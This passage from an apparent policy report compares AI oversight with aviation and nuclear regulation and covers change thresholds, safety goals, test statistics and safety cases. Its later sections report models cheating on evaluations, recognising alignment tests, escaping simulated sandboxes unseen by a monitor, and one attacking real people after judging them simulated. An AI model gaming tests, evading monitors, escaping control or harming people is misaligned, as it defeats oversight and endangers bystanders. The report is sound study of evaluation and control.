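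Anthropic's second trigger has a gap. In September the developer turned the filter off for only 200 customers, so the trigger doesn't require a system card, however dangerous one of those customers might be. It would have required one if the developer had turned the filter off for everyone. The trigger's wording also wouldn't have required a system card for the first release of Claude Mythos Preview, which went only to selected partners, though Anthropic published one.

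The developer could repeat the seemingly harmless March change every three months, and Heron's scores might go from 40 to 46, 52 and 58. Anthropic's first trigger compares each new version with the best model the developer has already deployed, so each would be only 6 points ahead of the last. The FAA would add the increases together, as it does with an aircraft's weight. An AI rule could do the same by comparing each version with the last one that officials or an independent evaluator had fully reviewed.

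The FAA's approach would reopen some review at every step, which might be too often. A developer that updates its model every week can't wait for an official each time. It could approve minor changes itself, using a method officials had already accepted. For example, it could rerun a fixed set of tests and confirm that no score had moved by more than an agreed amount since the last full review. The November change would not qualify as minor under that method. It would also meet the nuclear criterion for a different type of accident, because a model with a command line can damage computers directly, while one that only answers questions can do damage only if a person acts on what it writes.

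### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers should regulate the large companies at the frontier instead of trying to define which models are dangerous. The law they propose would apply to any company whose annual spending on AI research, or on computing, exceeded a set amount. In 2025 they estimated that five to ten US firms were working at the frontier. Regulators would look at everything a covered company does that creates serious risk, including how it protects secret training methods and watches for sabotage by its own staff.

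Ball and Ramakrishnan object mainly to how model-based laws use training compute. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by reasoning for longer. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding, but they say it almost certainly fell below the threshold. A rule that counts only training compute would miss Heron's change in November for the same reason.

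Even measuring the computing used to train a model is difficult. Developers often use one model to write training data for another, and it isn't obvious whether the first model's computing should count toward the second's total. It is also unclear how to count a run that fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, or a model that keeps learning after release. Legislatures may answer these questions differently. A recital in the EU's AI Act includes the computing used to make synthetic data, while California's definition mentions only the original training run and later modifications such as fine-tuning. By August 2026 three US states had laws requiring safety plans from frontier developers, according to ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), so the risk of conflicting definitions is growing.

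A company's annual spending is easier to establish, and it doesn't change when engineers merge two models or retrain one overnight. A rule that covers the company also avoids much of the argument about whether a model is new or already in internal use, because the company's duties don't depend on the answer.

A spending threshold could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that automated research may make it possible to train powerful models with less computing, which would make compute thresholds less reliable. Such models would also be cheaper to train, so a spending threshold would miss some of them too. A company might also divide its spending among subsidiaries, though a law can count them together, as California's does for revenue.

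Second, officials would still have to decide when to look again at a particular model. They could know that Heron's developer is a covered company and still not know whether the November change matters. Officials who concentrate on a company's procedures can also lose sight of its products, as the FAA did when it relied on auditing Boeing's paperwork.

Ball and Ramakrishnan still accept that some duties could concern a model's properties, within a system that covers the developer as a whole. California and Anthropic already combine the two approaches to some extent. California's heavier duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic's thresholds include both compute and money.

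Aviation and nuclear regulators oversee both the product and the company. The FAA certifies factories as well as aircraft designs, and the NRC reviews a reactor company's quality assurance program along with its reactor. For AI, a company's size could determine whether it has to keep a baseline and open its process to officials. Changes in a model's test results, safeguards or tools could determine when officials review the model again.

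## Whether there is a safety standard to review an AI model against

Once officials know which version of a product they are reviewing, they still have to decide whether it is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear regulators have numerical limits to help, such as no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nobody has agreed on such a limit for frontier AI models, and tests alone probably couldn't show that a model met one.

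### Where the numbers came from

An airliner's manufacturer must show that every catastrophic failure it can identify is "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill at least two people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. It defines "extremely improbable" as about one in a billion per flight hour. As a rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely.

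The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators assumed that airliners had about one severe accident per million flight hours, and that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of these. They therefore wanted Concorde to have less than one such accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every possible hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

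10^-6 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

The FAA adopted this approach in 1982. It has kept the values because aircraft designed to meet them have proved acceptably safe in service. But it warns that a good calculation isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

The NRC published trial safety goals in 1983 and final ones in 1986. According to an NRC summary, the goals are that nuclear plants should pose no more risk to society than competing ways of generating electricity and should not add significantly to other risks. An accident at a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to a neighbor's risk of accidental death, and the same percentage applies to the risk of dying from cancer.

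Engineers usually work with two figures that are easier to calculate. The average frequency of core damage should be below one in 10,000 per reactor-year (Kadak 2008, MIT course material). The usual figure for a large release of radioactive material before neighbors can evacuate is one in 100,000 per reactor-year. The first figure would allow core damage about once every 110 years across the roughly 90 US reactors.

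The NRC's safety goals are not strict limits. In 1997, the agency's advisory committee recommended making the core damage figure a fundamental goal, according to an NRC transcript. The commissioners later rejected even a version of that goal without a number and, according to an NRC memorandum, told staff to describe the safety goals as "goals" and not limits.

### Calculating a rate that nobody can observe

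Engineers calculate how often an accident would happen from parts that fail often enough to measure, because nobody can observe a new aircraft for a billion hours before certifying it. They use a fault tree, which starts with the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of failures that must all happen together and add the results for combinations that could each cause the accident alone.

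Suppose the pilots of an airliner would lose control of its nose in either of two situations:

- The main flight computer fails when its backup is already broken. The main computer fails once in a million hours. The backup fails once in 100,000 hours and mechanics check it every 100 hours, so the chance that it is broken at any moment is at most about 1 in 1,000. Together this gives 10^-6 × 10^-3 = 10^-9 per hour.
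- Both hydraulic systems fail in the same hour. Each fails once in 100,000 hours, which gives 10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10 per hour.

The total is 1.1 × 10^-9. That is slightly over the target, but the FAA's guidance allows a factor of three in such calculations.

The multiplication works only if the failures are independent. If both computers run the same software, and a bug stops both once in 10 million hours, the chance of losing both becomes about 90 times larger. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look separately for causes that could disable several systems at once.

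A developer could draw a similar tree for a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The model would have to answer a dangerous question, and a filter would have to miss the answer. If each safeguard failed once in 1,000 attempts, multiplying the two rates would give a one-in-a-million chance that both fail. That estimate would be far too optimistic, because attackers look for a prompt that defeats both safeguards and can reuse and share any they find.

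### What a clean test record can prove

If each trial has a probability p of failure, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean record, we can set this chance at 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

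A manufacturer would need 3 billion flight hours without a failure to show a failure rate of one per billion hours in this way. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to log those hours.

Test prompts take far fewer resources than flight hours. A developer could run a million of them and, if none produced a dangerous answer, put the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers at 3 in a million. For a service that handles a billion prompts a day, that would still allow up to 3,000 dangerous answers daily. Running 3 billion prompts without a dangerous answer would reduce the bound to one a day, which would take a lot of computing but not centuries. Testing is harder for a model that works alone for a day at a time, because 3,000 such tasks take more than eight years of running time, although many copies can share the work.

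An AI model can therefore be tested more times than an aircraft, but the rule of three holds only if the trials resemble real use. A developer's staff may write a million test prompts and still miss a trick that an ordinary user finds within a week.

### How the FAA deals with software

Software has a version of the same problem. Engineers can measure how fast a pump wears out, but a bug is present from the start and causes trouble only under certain conditions. The FAA accepts that testing every possible state of a complex system may be impossible, so it looks instead at how carefully the manufacturer developed the software.

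The usual standard is DO-178C, from the industry body RTCA. It sets more objectives for software whose failure could do more harm.

| Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| Major: passengers may be injured | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Hazardous: serious injuries or a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
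| Catastrophic: multiple deaths | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |

The manufacturer writes down what the software must do, then links each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the code. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome, and people who didn't write the code must do much of the checking. FAA staff or their designees typically audit the work four times: when the plans are ready, during coding, during testing and at the end.

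Meeting DO-178C's level A doesn't prove that software fails less than once in a billion hours, and the standard doesn't assign failure rates to its levels. The FAA relies on the process because it has decades of experience with software developed this way. The process also can't correct a bad requirement. The 737 MAX's MCAS software, for example, did what Boeing had specified.

### Auditing an AI training run

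*Catastrophic Liability*, by Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), recommends aviation's documentation and outside checks as a model for AI. It argues that these requirements helped aviation innovate by making legal liability more predictable. I find the recommendation more convincing than the claim about innovation, for which the paper offers little evidence.

Auditors could confirm that the developer screened its training data, kept the test questions out of it, ran every planned test and recorded the bad results along with the good. The four audits would also carry over fairly well, with one for the training plan, one during pre-training, one during post-training and one before release.

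The links between requirements and code would not carry over to AI models. Nobody can identify the weights that make a model refuse to help build a bomb, the way an engineer can identify the lines of code that make a flight computer ignore a broken sensor. An auditor could trace the requirement to 10,000 training examples of refusals, but the model might have learned to refuse only when a request resembles one of those examples. Running every statement of code during testing also has no good equivalent, because an auditor who knows that the tests ran all of a model's weights still knows almost nothing about which situations they covered.

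Grading a model by how serious its failures would be is also difficult. Aircraft engineers do this before they write the software. A general-purpose model has so many uses that its developer would probably have to put the whole model at the top level. An audit would still be useful, but mainly as evidence that the developer had done what it said it would do.

### What AI reviewers use instead

Most reviews of frontier models rely on capability thresholds. The developer describes a dangerous ability in advance and promises stronger protections if a model reaches it. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher biology threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. A threshold determines when a developer should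 add protections, but not how much risk may remain afterwards.

Test scores can overstate or understate a model's abilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in a test may seem to have an ability it lacks.

Red-teamers test the protections by trying to defeat them. In 2025, AISI reported that its experts needed several hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, up from minutes for an earlier generation of models. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this a roughly 40-fold improvement, but every system AISI tested was still vulnerable in some way.

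A safety standard could be set in hours of expert effort. For example, a rule might require a filter to withstand 200 hours of work by skilled attackers, and officials could check the result. But someone would have to justify choosing 200 hours when thousands of people may attack a popular model and only one has to succeed and publish the method.

A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear and aviation companies have long used safety cases. Belfield proposes that AI developers prepare one before a large training run, describing the abilities they expect the model to have, their security measures and their plans for testing. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, doubt that traditional safety cases could provide the certainty that nuclear uses of AI need.

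Anthropic's risk reports are similar to safety cases, and outsiders have begun to review them. In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assesses Anthropic's argument using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. Such reviewers can find gaps in the reasoning, but they have to take the underlying test results on trust. They also have no agreed level of risk to compare the conclusion with.

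### Models that suspect a test

AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it. In 96 percent of runs of one evaluation, the model considered whether it might be in an alignment test, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), which summarized AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for instance by giving it a chance to sabotage its user's work.

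This weakens the assumption that tests represent use. If a model behaves well in 3,000 trials but classified nearly all of them as possible tests, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 1 in 1,000 only for situations it would classify that way. It could behave quite differently in situations it classifies as real use, and another million similar trials wouldn't rule that out.

The 96 percent figure is less damning than it sounds. A model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or behave the same either way, and it may also wonder about this often in ordinary use. We would need to know how much the suspicion changes its behavior, and there is little public evidence on that. Anthropic's own audit found signs of test awareness influencing a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure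 the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company gave little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

Models can tell tests from real use fairly often. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the models picked out the test about 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Among each company's models, the newest did best. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the results don't show how often models consider whether they are being tested when no one asks.

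Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI hacking evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on bad grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A reviewer therefore can't assume that tests always make a model look safer than it is, or dismiss bad results because the model thought nothing was at stake.

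At least one outside evaluator has declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026). Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need access to models' internal workings to deal with this problem. With that access, they can suppress the internal signals associated with test awareness and see whether behavior changes. This check is promising, but it depends on finding the right signals.

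Officials could also put more weight on monitoring models in real use, but that is becoming harder too. In AISI's most weakly protected simulated sandbox, 45 percent of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without setting off a monitor that was given only its actions. For earlier models the figure was below 15 percent. Mythos 5.2 had its safeguards turned off, and it refused to attempt an escape in 64 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

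### Reviewing before there is a standard

If nobody can say how safe a model must be, the result of a review may depend on who does it. One official might block a model that another would allow, and a company with political connections might fare better than one without. Anthropic proposed limits for an agency partly to prevent this.

Early reactor regulation shows the worry is reasonable. In 1956, a company wanted to build Fermi, a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, about 30 miles from Detroit. Expert advisers told the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, that they didn't have enough information to be sure it would be safe. The commission had no detailed standard for such a reactor and approved construction anyway. In 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and some of the fuel melted, although nobody was hurt.

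But the commission couldn't have written a good standard in 1956, because hardly anyone had built a power reactor. Its staff reviewed plants case by case and turned much of what they learned into general design criteria, finished in 1971. By the time the NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986, about 100 power reactors were operating in the United States. If regulators had waited for a numerical standard before reviewing designs, they would have lacked most of the experience they used to write it.

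Jets followed a similar path, with worse consequences. The British Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, when regulators knew little about how repeated pressurization would weaken a cabin. Its maker had pressurized a test section thousands of times without trouble, but engineers had earlier put that section under extra-high pressure, which made it more resistant to fatigue than the aircraft in service. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators pressurized a whole fuselage repeatedly in a water tank until it failed, and regulators then demanded much better evidence about fatigue.

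The Comet is evidence against relying on tests that differ from real use, but it also shows why officials need to know more than whether a test was passed. A reviewer who knew the history of the test section could have questioned the result. Officials can likewise ask an AI developer whether a model recognized that it was being tested, even if they can't yet say what rate of recognition is acceptable.

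I think arbitrary reviews are much less of a worry when officials only want to understand a model than when they want to block it. Until there is a standard, officials should have to give reasons and let the company challenge them, and any block should expire quickly. Officials and the company could also agree on a standard for a single model, as the FAA did with Joby for its air taxi.

Regulators improved reactors and jets after accidents that killed few people or dozens, but the first serious accident with an AI model could be much worse, so officials would have to learn mainly from near misses. They would also need to know how much the models had been used, to work out how often near misses happen. Concorde's regulators could start with a rate of one severe accident per million flight hours because people had counted both the accidents and the hours. AI developers could start by reporting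 how many tasks their models complete inside the company, and how often a model got past one safeguard and was stopped only by another.
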